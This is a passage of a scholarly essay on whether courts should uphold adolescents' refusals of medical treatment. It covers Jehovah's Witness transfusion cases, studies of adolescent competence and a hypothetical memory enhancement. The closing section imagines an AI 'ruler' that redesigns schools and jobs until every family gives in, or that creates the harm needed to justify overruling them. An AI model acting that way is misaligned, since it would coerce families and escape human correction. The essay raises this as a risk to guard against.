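J was 17 years and 7 months old in April 2024. He was training as an electrician, had just passed his driving test and had become a baptized Jehovah's Witness nine months earlier. An obstruction had damaged his left kidney, which was providing 19 percent of his total kidney function instead of the normal half. Surgeons planned to insert a drainage tube and remove the obstruction in a single operation. J agreed to the operation but refused whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma, even if he would otherwise die. The hospital asked the High Court for permission to give him these blood products in an emergency.

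J's surgeon called the risk of severe bleeding "very small". He had done more than 190 similar operations and couldn't recall giving a transfusion in any of them. A second surgeon thought it extraordinarily unlikely that J would need blood, but didn't want to watch a child die in the operating theatre when he could do something about it. J accepted a technique that collects a patient's own blood and returns it, which works only if the bleeding is fairly slow.

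The hospital's lawyer argued that *Re W* and the decision on E and F can turn a judge's power to preserve life into a duty. Cobb answered that if any risk of death obliged him to authorize treatment, the young person's wider welfare would no longer matter. He had to balance the preservation of life against personal autonomy, which the Court of Appeal had called "two transcendent factors".

Several things favored upholding J's refusal. In six months he would be an adult, and neither the court nor his doctors could then interfere. He had listened closely to the surgeons in court, and Cobb was satisfied that J's views were his own and not his parents'. He had supported a dying school friend, so he had some experience of death. J said he would feel "violated" and "tormented" if he woke to find he had received blood, and Cobb accepted that he would enjoy life much less after being saved that way.

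Cobb also considered whether the decision could wait, with J having only the drainage tube now and the rest of the operation as an adult. The surgeons advised against this because the second operation would then carry a higher risk of bleeding, and leaving the kidney untreated could lead to sepsis or the loss of the kidney.

Cobb found the case extremely finely balanced and let the refusal stand. He declared that the doctors could lawfully withhold blood even if it might save J's life, unless J changed his mind before the operation. English judges had let two earlier refusals stand, but the doctors in those cases hadn't significantly opposed them. J's operation on April 24 succeeded, and he had no complications in the ten days afterwards.

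The outcome doesn't prove Cobb right, since J would have done equally well if the judge had authorized blood that nobody needed. The low risk doesn't decide the case by itself either, because it affects both sides. Doctors would have used the order only if J bled severely, so a small chance of bleeding meant a small chance of dying without blood and an equally small chance of receiving it against his will. A low risk favors the refusal because a young person who loses in court has been overruled even if he never bleeds.

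Let *q* be the chance of severe bleeding, *L* the loss if J dies, *V* the loss if he survives with blood he didn't want, and *G* the loss from being overruled at all. If blood would save him, an order does more good than harm when

*q*(*L* − *V*) > *G*

With invented values of 1,000 for *L*, 300 for *V* and 1 for *G*, the order is worth making only if the chance of severe bleeding is above 1 in 700. The refusal should therefore stand if the chance is 1 in 1,000 but not if it is 1 in 100. The surgeon's record isn't enough to distinguish between these rates, because even if 1 patient in 100 needed blood, a surgeon would have about a 15 percent chance of doing 190 operations without a transfusion. Someone who thinks a competent refusal binds would reject the whole calculation, because it lets a large enough *q* outweigh any objection J could make.

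If J had bled to death in 2024, he would have died partly for a rule that Jehovah's Witnesses dropped just before his twentieth birthday. But Cobb had to assess the beliefs J held at the time, and an adult Witness who died that April after refusing blood would have been just as unlucky.

### Recent cases in which courts authorized treatment

The Scottish case in which Lady Tait discussed the 1991 Act concerned a 14-year-old Witness facing a procedure with a very low risk of needing blood. Her doctors accepted that she was capable of refusing, and a court-appointed representative found her mature and well-informed. Lady Tait authorized transfusions as a last resort for up to 14 days after the procedure. The girl had accepted that the doctors could give her blood if a court ordered it, although she expected them to respect her wishes as far as they could. J, however, had expected to be devastated.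 That difference and the three years between them give some basis for the different results.

In February 2026 the Irish High Court made a similar order for a 16-year-old in late pregnancy, whose age and first pregnancy raised her risk of heavy bleeding. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* reports that she had chosen not to be baptized and wasn't strongly involved in her religion. Her doctor thought her judgment was "clouded by her religious beliefs", but that objection would apply equally to J and every adult Witness. A much better reason for the order is that she seems to have half wanted the court to overrule her. She said it would be easier if someone else decided, though she would still feel guilty.

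The third patient, a 15-year-old in the Australian state of Victoria, refused a stem cell transplant for non-religious reasons. She had developed a second blood cancer after treatment for leukemia, and her chance of long-term survival without the transplant was as low as 5 percent. According to Mondaq, she said she was exhausted and the treatment was worse than the cancer. She worried about infertility, organ damage and at least six weeks in hospital, and she no longer trusted her doctors. Her mother also opposed the transplant. The judge found that the girl wasn't *Gillick* competent because anger at the medical team had impaired her ability to evaluate its advice, and he or she authorized the transplant.

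That finding is questionable, because a patient can be angry and still understand that she'll probably die. If competence requires trusting one's doctors, few patients who refuse their advice will count as competent. The court could have reached the same result more candidly by accepting that she might be competent and overruling her because the danger was so great.

A London case involved another 15-year-old with leukemia, known as GH. She and her mother had doubted that she needed more treatment, but they agreed to it after doctors explained further test results. A psychiatrist found no clear sign that she lacked competence. The judge still declared that the treatment was in her best interests, partly in case she withdrew her consent. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) comments that cases like this might suggest *Gillick* is "crumbling as a meaningful concept". GH's case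 shows how little a court may rely on a competent minor's consent when her life is at stake, although the court did not override a refusal.

| Patient | Age | Danger | Reasons for refusing | Judged competent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, England, 2021 | 16 years 8 months | Very small risk of severe bleeding | Witness beliefs | Yes | Blood authorized |
| F, England, 2021 | 17 years 5 months | Possible severe bleeding from a torn spleen | Witness beliefs | Yes | Blood authorized |
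| J, England, 2024 | 17 years 7 months | Very small risk of severe bleeding | Witness beliefs | Yes | Refusal stood |
| Girl in Scotland, 2025 | 14 | Very low risk of needing blood | Witness beliefs | Yes | Blood authorized |
| Girl in Ireland, 2026 | 16 | Raised risk of heavy bleeding in childbirth | Witness upbringing, with mixed feelings | Doubtful | Blood authorized |
| Girl in Victoria, 2026 | 15 | Survival as low as 5% without a transplant | Exhaustion, side effects, distrust | No | Transplant authorized |
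| GH, England, 2026 | 15 | Death without treatment | Earlier doubts, then agreed | No clear sign that she wasn't | Treatment authorized |

Only J's refusal stood, though he and F were both competent boys of the same religion and J was just two months older. Neither age nor understanding explains the different outcomes. University Hospital Southampton predicts that courts will keep granting almost all applications to override such refusals, and J's success probably depended a good deal on how well he gave evidence. An adolescent shouldn't have to impress a judge to keep control of his body. But a law that made every competent refusal binding would also have to let the Scottish girl bleed to death at 14.

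### Refusing something you don't need

The boy who refuses the memory procedure will reach 18 without it, so Nolan's reason for overruling minors doesn't apply to him. Balcombe's reason doesn't apply either, because keeping an ordinary memory isn't a severe permanent injury.

The three stages from the decision on E and F lead to the same answer. The refusal carries no risk to his health, and if the procedure still works at 18, nobody has to act now. That could be enough for a judge to decide the case. Refusal is also easier to reverse than consent, because he can still agree next month but could never undo the procedure.

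Overruling him would also involve more force than most of the blood cases did. J's hospital sought an order that doctors would almost certainly never have used. An order for the memory procedure would achieve nothing unless somebody performed the procedure on an unwilling boy. He would certainly suffer the intrusion, and the benefit would be a better memory a few years earlier than he could have chosen it.

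The Court of Appeal expects a competent young person's decision to prevail in most cases, and connects the duty to intervene with irreparable and disproportionate consequences. Doing a little worse in chemistry is neither irreparable nor disproportionate, even though a judge who took the welfare principle literally could count better exam results as a gain, and a provider could use the well-being defense to argue the same.

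Even those who defend the asymmetry between consent and refusal have little reason to overrule the boy. Manson wants others to keep a limited power to override refusals as a backstop, which Tucker describes as covering refusals that risk death or severe harm. Outside that range, the adolescent's refusal is as effective as his consent. Tucker's concern for self-government also favors letting the boy decide, because a safe decision about his own body is good practice in governing himself.

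If his parents want the procedure, Ross would probably let them insist, and on Lord Donaldson's view their consent could protect a doctor from legal action if the procedure counted as treatment. Their consent would then make the procedure lawful, but it wouldn't give the doctor a good reason to perform it. Lord Donaldson was explaining how a doctor could lawfully treat a sick child who refused, whereas this boy is well.

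### When refusing means never

If the procedure stops working at 16, the boy's refusal at 15 will still bind him at 40. Someone who accepts Feinberg's argument could say that courts overruled minors in the transfusion cases because the choice couldn't be undone, not because it risked death, and that this refusal can't be undone either. The second of the three stages no longer settles the matter, because waiting would lose the whole benefit.

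This is a serious argument, but losing one option is different from losing all of them. A boy who dies at 15 will never choose anything again, while a man with an ordinary memory still has a reasonable range of lives to choose from, as the six-year-old would. Adolescents also close off options by dropping mathematics or giving up the violin, and few people would use force to stop them.

The boy's refusal is also evidence about what he will want as a man, which nobody could have got by asking him at six. Suppose that 70 percent of boys would grow up to be glad they had the procedure, and that one in five of them refuses it at 15, compared with four in five of the others. Out of 100 boys, 14 of the first group and 24 of the second will refuse, so a boy who refuses has only about a 37 percent chance of being glad of it later. In the earlier timing formula, with a benefit of 10, a loss of 6 and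 no second chance, acting now required a chance above 37.5 percent. His refusal is therefore just enough reason not to go ahead, even before counting any harm from using force. If fifteen-year-olds refused almost at random, a refusal would be much weaker evidence.

A deadline is still a good reason to check that the refusal is settled. GH changed her mind when her doctors explained her test results, and no one had to force her. A provider could explain what the boy would lose, let him talk to adults who had accepted and refused, and ask again before the deadline. Asking him every week would put pressure on him to give in.

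The answer changes if Ross would count the enhancement as a basic need, such as the only protection against a common and lethal infection. Refusing it would be much more like refusing a blood transfusion, and a court would have the same reason to keep the adolescent alive until he could choose as an adult.

### When the adolescent says yes and his parents say no

Under *Gillick*, the joint account works in a competent fifteen-year-old's favor, since his own authorization is enough for a treatment that his parents oppose.

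Courts have recently reconsidered how far this extends to treatments with lasting effects. Keira Bell received puberty blockers at 16, later had testosterone and surgery, and came to regret her transition. She joined a case in which the High Court, in 2020, found it doubtful that a child of 14 or 15 could weigh the long-term consequences of puberty blockers. Hawkins and Curtice report that the Court of Appeal overturned this ruling in 2021, restoring *Gillick* as the guidance for patients under 16. One person's regret doesn't show how common regret is, but it is a reason for a doctor to ask whether a boy who wants a better memory has thought about living with it at 40.

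For enhancement, it may be better to require consent from both the adolescent and the parents. Lord Donaldson suggested something like this for organ donation in *Re W*. He thought the statutory power of 16- and 17-year-olds to consent to treatment didn't cover donation, because giving away an organ doesn't treat the donor. He found it inconceivable that a doctor would take a minor's organ without the consent of both the minor and the parents. The memory procedure resembles donation because the boy isn't ill, though unlike a donor he stands to gain from it.

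If the procedure will still work at 18, requiring both signatures delays a boy who wants it by no more than three years. That seems a reasonable wait to avoid a permanent change that his parents think is a mistake, especially since he'll go on living with them. If it stops working at 16, their veto lasts for life, and Gheaus's demand for a reason that concerns the boy's good becomes much more pressing. A court could settle such a disagreement. If his parents wanted the procedure and he didn't, his claim would be stronger than theirs, because overriding his refusal would mean using force on him, while respecting it would disappoint them.

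### *Re S* and non-medical decisions

English courts' decisions on *Gillick* competence may apply to an enhancement only if it counts as medical treatment. S was a London teenager whose parents feared he was joining a gang. In March 2024 they took him to Ghana on what he thought was a visit to relatives and left him there. He found solicitors in London and asked the High Court to order his return. A judge refused, but in 2025 the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal and ordered a new hearing.

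Everyone agreed that S, by then 14, was *Gillick* competent, and his lawyers argued that a court therefore needed clear and compelling reasons to override his wishes. McFarlane rejected this because *Gillick* legally concerns only a young person's ability to consent to medical treatment. In a dispute about where a child should live, it is no more than a "convenient label" for maturity. A mature child's wishes may still carry much more weight than a younger child's. McFarlane allowed the appeal partly because the first judge hadn't shown that he had properly weighed how unhappy S was in Ghana.

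McFarlane had no reason to say whether an operation on a healthy child is medical treatment. Michael Lewis, a psychologist at Cardiff University, argues in *Gillick competence – researchers need to recalibrate* that the ruling affects research, because studies aren't done to treat their participants. He concludes that researchers in England and Wales can't safely enrol anyone under 18 on that person's consent alone. If he is right, the same reasoning could apply to the memory procedure. A fifteen-year-old's consent would then have no legal force on its own, and his parents' refusal would stand unless a court intervened.

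*Gillick* gives a good reason not to read *Re S* so broadly. It was about contraception, which healthy girls use, so medical treatment must include some things that doctors do for people who have no disease, and it could include an injection that improves memory. A rule that depended on disease would also produce odd results for the two short boys who might receive growth hormone. The one with a pituitary disorder could consent for himself, while the one with short parents would need their permission for the same injections.

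The position at 16 and 17 isn't much clearer. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Appeal confirms Gillick competence is limited to medical consent* (2025) advises that young people with mental capacity can generally make their own decisions, such as where to live. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Gillick is not a universal test* objects that the Mental Capacity Act covers this age group only where a statute provides for it. Scottish law may be more generous to younger adolescents, because the 1991 Act refers to a medical "procedure or treatment" and a procedure need not be therapeutic.

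Parliament could avoid the question by banning some enhancements for minors. It is an offense to tattoo anyone under 18 in the United Kingdom except for medical reasons, and England bans cosmetic Botox injections for the same age group. Both bans apply even if a parent consents. They work because people can wait until they are 18 for a tattoo or Botox, but a similar ban on a procedure that works only in childhood would stop anyone from ever benefiting from it.

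*Re S* could do more harm to a boy who refuses the memory procedure. If the procedure isn't medical treatment, he can't rely directly on the judges' strong inclination to respect a competent patient's wishes, and his parents could claim authority to approve it as part of raising him. He would then have less legal protection against a procedure he doesn't need than against one that might save his life. A court shouldn't accept that result, because parents hold their authority for the child's benefit, and it is hard to see how forcing an unnecessary procedure on a boy who understands and rejects it would benefit him. He could also find a solicitor, as S did.

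## What is known about how well adolescents decide

Whether a fifteen-year-old's refusal of the memory procedure deserves the same respect as an adult's depends partly on how well people his age make decisions. A judge in a case like J's assesses one young person, sometimes within hours, while psychologists compare groups of different ages. Psychologists have mostly found that by their middle teens people reason about as well as adults, at least when nobody is rushing them. They know much less about whether a teenager will still agree with his decision ten years later.

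Researchers usually divide competence into four abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about the alternatives and expressing a choice. A boy might understand that the memory procedure is permanent without appreciating that at 40 he will still be unable to forget an argument.

### Hypothetical treatment choices

Weithorn and Campbell (1982), in *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions*, gave hypothetical treatment choices to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 and scored their answers by four legal standards of competence. According to the summary of this study in *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001), the fourteen-year-olds did not differ from the adults. The nine-year-olds understood the information and reasoned about it less well, but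 the treatments they preferred were just as reasonable.

A child can pick a sensible option without being able to give good reasons for it. If a provider judged competence by whether a child made the choice the provider thought right, many nine-year-olds would pass, and a thoughtful 15-year-old who disagreed might fail.

With only about 24 people at each age, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even if the typical fourteen-year-old scored lower than two-thirds of adults, a comparison of two groups of 24 would miss the gap about seven times in ten. The participants also didn't have to live with their choices. Woolard, Reppucci and Redding (1996) called the field's empirical foundation, including this study, "fragile".

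Hawkins and Curtice, by contrast, describe the literature as unanimous that adolescents can pass tests of legal competence. The two descriptions can both be right, since a few small studies can all agree. *Why is it hard to make progress in assessing children's decision-making competence?* reports that only two earlier studies had covered all four abilities. In one of them, adolescents with anorexia had more trouble reasoning about treatment than healthy adolescents did. That finding is a reason for caution about a patient like the girl in *Re W*, but not about a healthy boy declining an enhancement. He resembles the volunteers in a study of hypothetical decisions more closely than most hospital patients do.

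Some tests of competence are so easy that nearly every child passes, so they can't show when competence begins. Billick and colleagues asked 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18 a set of 19 questions, such as what their medicine would do and whether there was anything bad about it, and all but two passed. The researchers had adapted their pass mark from a questionnaire for adult psychiatric patients, so they acknowledged that children might need a different pass mark.

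Adults don't always do well either. Billick and colleagues describe an earlier study of 50 adults who had voluntarily entered a psychiatric hospital. Half didn't know that they could refuse medication, although the staff had told them. Hawkins and Curtice quote a commentator who thought that many adults might fail the *Gillick* test. It is therefore fairer to compare the fifteen-year-old with the adults whose refusals doctors already accept than with an ideal patient who has read and understood everything.

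### Children deciding about real research

In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, the Dutch team of Hein, Troost and colleagues (2014) interviewed 161 patients aged 6 to 18 who had a real decision to make, because their doctors were inviting them to join a study. The MacArthur interview takes 15 to 20 minutes and covers all four abilities. By this measure, 100 of the children were competent. Competence was unlikely below the age of 9.6 and probable above 11.2.

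The researchers compared the interview scores with experts' judgments of the same children. Between a child the experts considered competent and one they didn't, the competent child would have the higher score about 78 percent of the time. That is much better than guessing, but the interview could still easily be wrong about any one child.

A second paper, *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research* (Hein, Troost and colleagues, 2015), examined what else predicted competence. Age explained more than half of the variation and intelligence about another eighth. Experience of illness made no detectable difference, although people often assume that a child who has spent years in hospital understands more than a healthy one. Parents were more likely than the experts to judge that a child could decide well. They thought 125 of the children could, but the experts disagreed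 about 33 of those.

The second paper also bears on the claim that refusing takes more competence than agreeing. Of the 64 children who agreed to take part in a study, 48 (75 percent) were competent, compared with 34 of the 62 who declined (55 percent). Once the researchers had allowed for age, intelligence and background, the child's decision did not significantly help to predict competence, even in combination with risk, complexity and the parents' opinion. The original difference most likely arose because younger children, who were less often competent, declined more often. It is therefore probably not a reason to trust a minor's agreement more than a refusal by a minor of the same age.

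These results apply only loosely to the fifteen-year-old. The children's average age was 10.6, so few were in their late teens. They were deciding about research, and nine in ten of the decisions carried little or no risk. An extra blood test is probably easier to imagine than a lifetime of better memory. Hein and colleagues wrote that decisions about treatment still needed study.

### When thinking skills stop improving

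Other researchers measure the mental skills that deciding requires. Psychologists use the term executive function for the ability to hold information in mind, resist impulses, plan, and switch between tasks. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets with 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The participants did 17 tasks between them. One task requires looking away from a light that appears on a screen, despite the natural impulse to look at it.

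Performance improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and more slowly from 15 to 18, then levelled off between 18 and 20. On the tasks where age mattered, over 95 percent of the improvement in accuracy came before 18. Two of the datasets followed the same people over several years, so the pattern isn't just a difference between generations.

This puts the end of development a little later than some earlier studies did, but the remaining gap is small compared with the differences among people of the same age. For example, if the average fifteen-year-old were 0.3 standard deviations below the average adult, 38 percent of fifteen-year-olds would outperform the average adult.

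Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found that one general ability accounted for most of the improvement with age. But *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, which followed Chinese adolescents aged 10 to 18, found that inhibition, task-switching and memory updating behaved as three separate skills from about 11 to 15, after which the first two merged. A thirteen-year-old who remembers every detail of an explanation may therefore still struggle to resist an impulse, so a good score on one kind of task is weaker evidence of the other skills at that age.

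None of these tasks involves a decision that matters to the person making it. The American researchers used emotionally neutral tasks, and they note that their averages don't describe every individual and may not hold in other countries. Several of the tasks also test memory. Competence requires only enough ability for the decision, so the boy could be competent to refuse the memory procedure even if, as a provider might claim, it would make him better at deciding whether to have it. If an ordinary memory were too poor for this choice, no unenhanced adult would be competent to refuse the procedure either.

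### Calm decisions and pressured ones

According to UC Irvine, the American Psychological Association had described teenagers as competent to make sound decisions about healthcare but too shortsighted and impulsive to deserve the death penalty. Laurence Steinberg, a psychologist at Temple University, and his colleagues argued that these views are consistent because the situations differ. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* summarizes their evidence, from more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. Reasoning and memory matured by about 16, but self-control and attention to the future, especially around other people, did not fully mature until the twenties.

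Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated much of the work with more than 5,200 people in 11 countries, including China, Colombia, Kenya and Sweden. They measured cognitive capacity by asking people to repeat strings of digits backwards, hold information in mind and list words quickly. They measured psychosocial maturity with four other tests:

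- a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence
- choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later
- a card game in which players have to learn to avoid the losing decks
- a puzzle that shows how long people stop to think before their first move

Icenogle and colleagues found that cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then changed little, while psychosocial maturity kept rising past 18. They therefore propose two legal ages, perhaps 16 for decisions where time pressure, strong emotion and coercion are unlikely to impair judgment, and 18 or later for decisions where they might.

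The first finding held up across countries better than the second. In Jordan and Kenya, psychosocial maturity showed no significant change with age, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-twenties. Icenogle's team tested each person only once, so some differences between age groups could reflect when people were born rather than how people mature. The team also tested people individually, and a teenager's questionnaire answers about peer pressure may not predict what he'll do with his friends watching.

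Hawkins and Curtice report that both adults and adolescents take more risks in groups than alone, and that the effect is stronger in adolescents. Teenagers are no more likely than adults to think they are invulnerable. When they do something reckless, they generally understand the danger and do it anyway because of how they feel or who is with them, so explaining the facts again wouldn't help much.

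Refusing the memory procedure is usually a calm decision. The boy isn't in pain, no surgeon is waiting, and he can think about it for months. In this respect he is better placed than many of the young people whose refusals reach a court, such as F after his motorcycle accident. If the two-age proposal is right, a sixteen-year-old's refusal of enhancement falls under the earlier age. The boy is 15, slightly below that age, though the curve has nearly flattened by then.

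A boy may still be under pressure from friends who are all having the procedure, from parents who badly want it, or from the provider. *Medical Practitioners, Adolescents and Informed Consent* (Cave and Stavrinides, 2013) reports clinicians' accounts that minors frequently agree to treatment when someone tells them they must. Such agreement is weak evidence of what a young person wants. If the boy keeps refusing while everyone around him wants him to accept, he has shown some of the resistance to influence that adolescents are supposed to lack. His refusal would be more suspect if his friends had decided together to reject enhancement.

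Impatience could lead an adolescent to refuse or to accept unwisely. A boy might refuse because the session clashes with a football match, and give up decades of benefit for one afternoon. Another might accept because he has exams in June, and hardly consider how he'll feel about his memory at 40. The second mistake is usually worse, since a refusal is easier to reverse. So the evidence on psychosocial immaturity gives a provider more reason to be careful about a hasty acceptance than about a refusal.

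### Whether his reasons will last

The tests described so far measure how an adolescent handles information. A high score at 16 doesn't show that his religion, ambitions or idea of a good life will be the same at 30, because a person can reason well from a belief he later abandons. Even the researchers who followed people for years tracked how well they did the tasks, not whether they kept their values.

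Surveys of religion provide some evidence about values. In 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of American adults raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified as Witnesses, compared with 65 percent of those raised as evangelical Protestants who still identified as evangelicals. At first sight, this suggests that about two in three young Witnesses who refuse blood for religious reasons will later leave the religion.

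That inference is too quick, because Pew asked adults how they were raised, and its figure therefore includes people who had stopped believing by 12 and would never have refused a transfusion at 17. Suppose that 50 of every 100 children raised as Witnesses are still committed at 17, and that nobody who has drifted away by then comes back. The 34 who are still Witnesses as adults must all come from those 50, so 68 percent of the committed teenagers stay. If 80 are still committed at 17, only about 43 percent of them stay. The survey can't distinguish between these cases. It is also weak evidence about someone like J, who had chosen baptism and defended his beliefs in court.

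Some adolescents keep their views into adulthood, and others change them. The boy whom Mr Justice Ward overruled in 1990 held the same belief as an adult and died because of it. Keira Bell changed her mind about a treatment she had wanted at 16.

Values other than religious ones may be unsettled at this age too. The political scientist M. Kent Jennings and his colleagues interviewed American high school seniors in 1965 and reinterviewed them several times over the next three decades. The students' political loyalties shifted most in the first years after school and then became more stable. A provider could cite this as a reason to delay permanent choices until the middle twenties, but the same reasoning would restrict people of 20, whose refusals doctors accept without asking whether they'll hold the same opinions at 26.

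Adults change their commitments too. About two-thirds of the adult Witnesses in Pew's survey were raised outside the religion, and many must have joined as adults. If a likely change of mind were enough to set aside a refusal, a doctor could overrule a 45-year-old who had recently converted.

The stability of the boy's values matters mainly if he has to decide about the memory procedure at 15 or never. Even then, a prediction that his values will change doesn't imply that he'll come to want the procedure. A boy who refuses at 15 because his church forbids it might later leave the church and still refuse because he likes his memory as it is.

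### J's forecast

When J told the court in April 2024 that receiving blood components would torment him, he was predicting his own feelings. In September 2026 his church left the decision whether to accept those components to each member's conscience.

The new teaching does not mean that his torment would have lasted 29 months or that he would now accept the treatment. A Witness who may follow his conscience can still refuse, and J had given his own reasons in court. His refusal also covered whole blood, which his church still forbids. If doctors had given him red cells in 2024, the new teaching might have relieved him, or it might have made him angrier that nobody had waited. Either way, he would have spent the months before the change believing that doctors had violated him.

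The new teaching doesn't show that the ruling was wrong either, since Cobb had to go by the beliefs J held at the time. Even a judge who correctly guessed that the teaching would change would have needed to know when it would change and what J would think of it.

The case shows how much a sincere forecast can depend on things outside the person making it. J could reliably report what he believed and how he would feel the next morning, but he couldn't know what his church would teach in two years, so his prediction about the rest of his life deserved less confidence. This has little to do with his being 17, because a 50-year-old Jehovah's Witness would have been in the same position.

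How much a mistaken forecast matters depends on the other stakes. In the earlier formula for J's case, unwanted blood counted as a loss of 300, against 1,000 for death, and an order was worth making if the chance of severe bleeding was above 1 in 700. If J's distress would have faded and the loss was only 50, the threshold falls to 1 in 950, which is hardly different. But if his distress would have ruined most of his life and the loss was 900, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. A judge therefore needs to be most careful about a forecast of lasting misery when the predicted misery is nearly as bad as death.

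A boy who refuses the memory procedure may also predict that he would hate living with it. The provider's prediction that he would be grateful has the same weakness, because he could end up in a job, a marriage or a religion in which forgetting matters more than it does now. The provider may have useful evidence about how other people have felt afterwards, but it can't know his future circumstances any better than he can.

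### Choosing an age line

Nothing in these studies suggests that people suddenly become able to reason about treatment when they turn 18. Most of the improvement comes earlier and is gradual, so 16 is no more a natural boundary than 15 or 17. A legislature may still want a fixed age because it is easy to apply and hard to manipulate, but the studies don't establish what that age should be.

Research can also estimate how many children an age cutoff would misclassify. For the Dutch children, the best single cutoff was 10.4 years. It would have excluded 19 of the 100 competent children and admitted about 10 of the 61 who weren't competent, misclassifying about 18 percent overall. A cutoff of 9.6 years would have excluded only 10 competent children but admitted more who weren't competent. Research on child development can't settle which cutoff to use, because that depends on whether it is worse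 to exclude a competent child or to rely on one who isn't competent.

English judges have sometimes made this choice without saying so. Cave and Stavrinides explain that the law can demand more proof of competence as the likely outcome gets worse. They think the standard was arguably impossible to meet in some refusal cases. A finding of incompetence may then reflect the danger of refusing rather than the patient's competence, as it may have done for the Australian girl who refused a transplant.

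Wrongly overruling a competent fifteen-year-old who refuses the memory procedure is usually worse than wrongly honoring the refusal of one who isn't competent, because nobody can undo the procedure. That is a reason to honor a refusal even when his competence is in some doubt, though a weaker one if he will never get another chance to have the procedure.

No experiment can measure how many mistakes a person is entitled to make. Suppose researchers followed thousands of people and found that fifteen-year-olds came to regret 30 percent of their refusals and adults 25 percent. Those figures would show that adults choose somewhat better, but not that the five-point gap justifies taking the decision away from fifteen-year-olds. If the same gap existed between 25-year-olds and 45-year-olds, hardly anyone would let a doctor overrule the 25-year-olds because of it.

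## What changes when an AI system holds the power to overrule

If 45-year-olds regret slightly fewer of their choices than 25-year-olds do, that doesn't entitle them to choose for younger people. But an AI system might one day predict regret far better than any adult. Suppose parents are wrong 25 percent of the time about whether a better memory will suit their child, and the system offering the procedure is wrong 2 percent of the time. A gap that large is harder to dismiss, especially if the child can have the procedure only once.

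How much the gap matters depends on what the system has the power to do and on why the family's refusal deserved respect.

### Adviser, provider, decider and ruler

In the memory example, an AI system could advise the family, carry out the procedure, decide disputes about it, or rule, which here means being able to enforce its decisions on everyone. Honoring a refusal requires something different in each of these roles.

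An AI system that only advises has no procedure to withhold, so it honors a refusal by giving the parents accurate information, including the case against its own recommendation, and by dropping the subject once they have decided. This restraint matters more as systems become more persuasive, because a system that could talk almost any parent into agreeing would rarely need to overrule one. If the fifteen-year-old privately says he wants the procedure, the adviser may keep his confidence, as a doctor would, but it shouldn't help him have the procedure without his parents' knowledge.

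Restricting an AI system to advice could lead to harm. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans serving ants to show what a superintelligent AI that served humanity might be like. In one scenario, the humans may inform the ants but may not act for them. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and many ants die of a fungus. If an AI could only give advice about a sick child, the harm could be just as severe. The harm is much smaller with enhancement, because parents who ignore the advice still have a healthy child.

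To honor a refusal, a provider must neither carry out the procedure nor punish the family for refusing. If the same system teaches the girl arithmetic, it should teach her just as well after her parents have said no. It can reasonably repeat the offer when something has changed, such as when a safer version becomes available or a deadline is approaching.

An AI system that decides these disputes can't promise to honor every refusal, since the people who come to it disagree. If it rules for a fifteen-year-old who wants the procedure, it overrules his parents' refusal. It must still give them a hearing, a standard announced beforehand, reasons they can read and a way to appeal. It also has to be independent of the provider. Great Ormond Street Hospital, for example, however sure its doctors were, needed a court's permission to withdraw Charlie Gard's ventilator.

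That independence would be hard to achieve if copies of one AI system did both jobs. Suppose a judge reaches the wrong result in 5 percent of cases. If three such judges decide by majority and make their mistakes independently, they will be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. Three copies of one system that receive the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, so the panel would still be wrong in about 5 percent of cases. A family that appealed from one copy to another would usually get the same answer.

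Besides leaving the girl alone, a ruler must stop other people from forcing the procedure on her and keep life manageable for someone with an ordinary memory. Otherwise it could redesign schools and jobs around enhanced memories and wait for every family to give in, without overruling any of them. It could also create the serious harm that would justify overruling the last family to refuse. Unlike a provider, a ruler controls how fast her classmates' lessons go, so it can't treat her disadvantage as a fixed fact that leaves it no choice.

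### What better knowledge would change

Several arguments for honoring refusals depend on what people don't know. One is that the six-year-old's parents know her better than a provider does. A system that had tutored her daily since she was three, and had followed thousands of similar children into adulthood, might understand better than her parents how forgetting affects her sleep. The argument would then favor deferring to the system. But the system could learn this much about her only by observing her closely for years, which her parents could also refuse.

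Reliable forecasts for each child would also weaken Green's doubt that anyone can predict whether a better memory will improve a life. They would weaken part of the reasoning in *Yoder* as well, because Chief Justice Burger could hardly have called Wisconsin's fears speculative if the state had had such forecasts.

The view that the child's interests should decide therefore gains the most from a well-informed AI. In the earlier calculation, a provider needed to be more than 70 percent confident that a childhood-only procedure would suit the girl before overruling her parents. A system that was justifiably 98 percent confident would meet that requirement. But even certainty wouldn't justify overruling them if doing so did as much harm as the procedure did good, or if she would lose little by waiting until 18.

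Better forecasts also can't settle the matter if most women who had the procedure at six are glad of it and most women with ordinary memories wouldn't ask for it. A system could predict both proportions exactly and still have to decide which group's view to follow.

Better knowledge could strengthen the fifteen-year-old's refusal. A system that tests competence more accurately than today's interviews might remove any doubt about whether he understands the choice. The same system might also predict, with 95 percent confidence, that he will regret refusing when he is 40, and it should tell him so. But a doctor who could make the same prediction about a competent adult would still have to accept the adult's refusal. If the boy is equally competent, the prediction justifies talking to him but not overruling him.

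Some reasons against overruling a refusal don't depend on ignorance or on who is entitled to decide. Overruling a family can damage it, and forcing a procedure on an unwilling boy injures him even if the forecast of its benefit is accurate. Diekema's harm threshold rests on a judgment that having an ordinary memory isn't a serious harm, and measuring the memory more precisely doesn't refute that judgment.

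| Premise | What it depends on | For the six-year-old | For the fifteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents know the child best | Knowledge | Weakens if the system knows her better | Was already weaker, since he knows himself |
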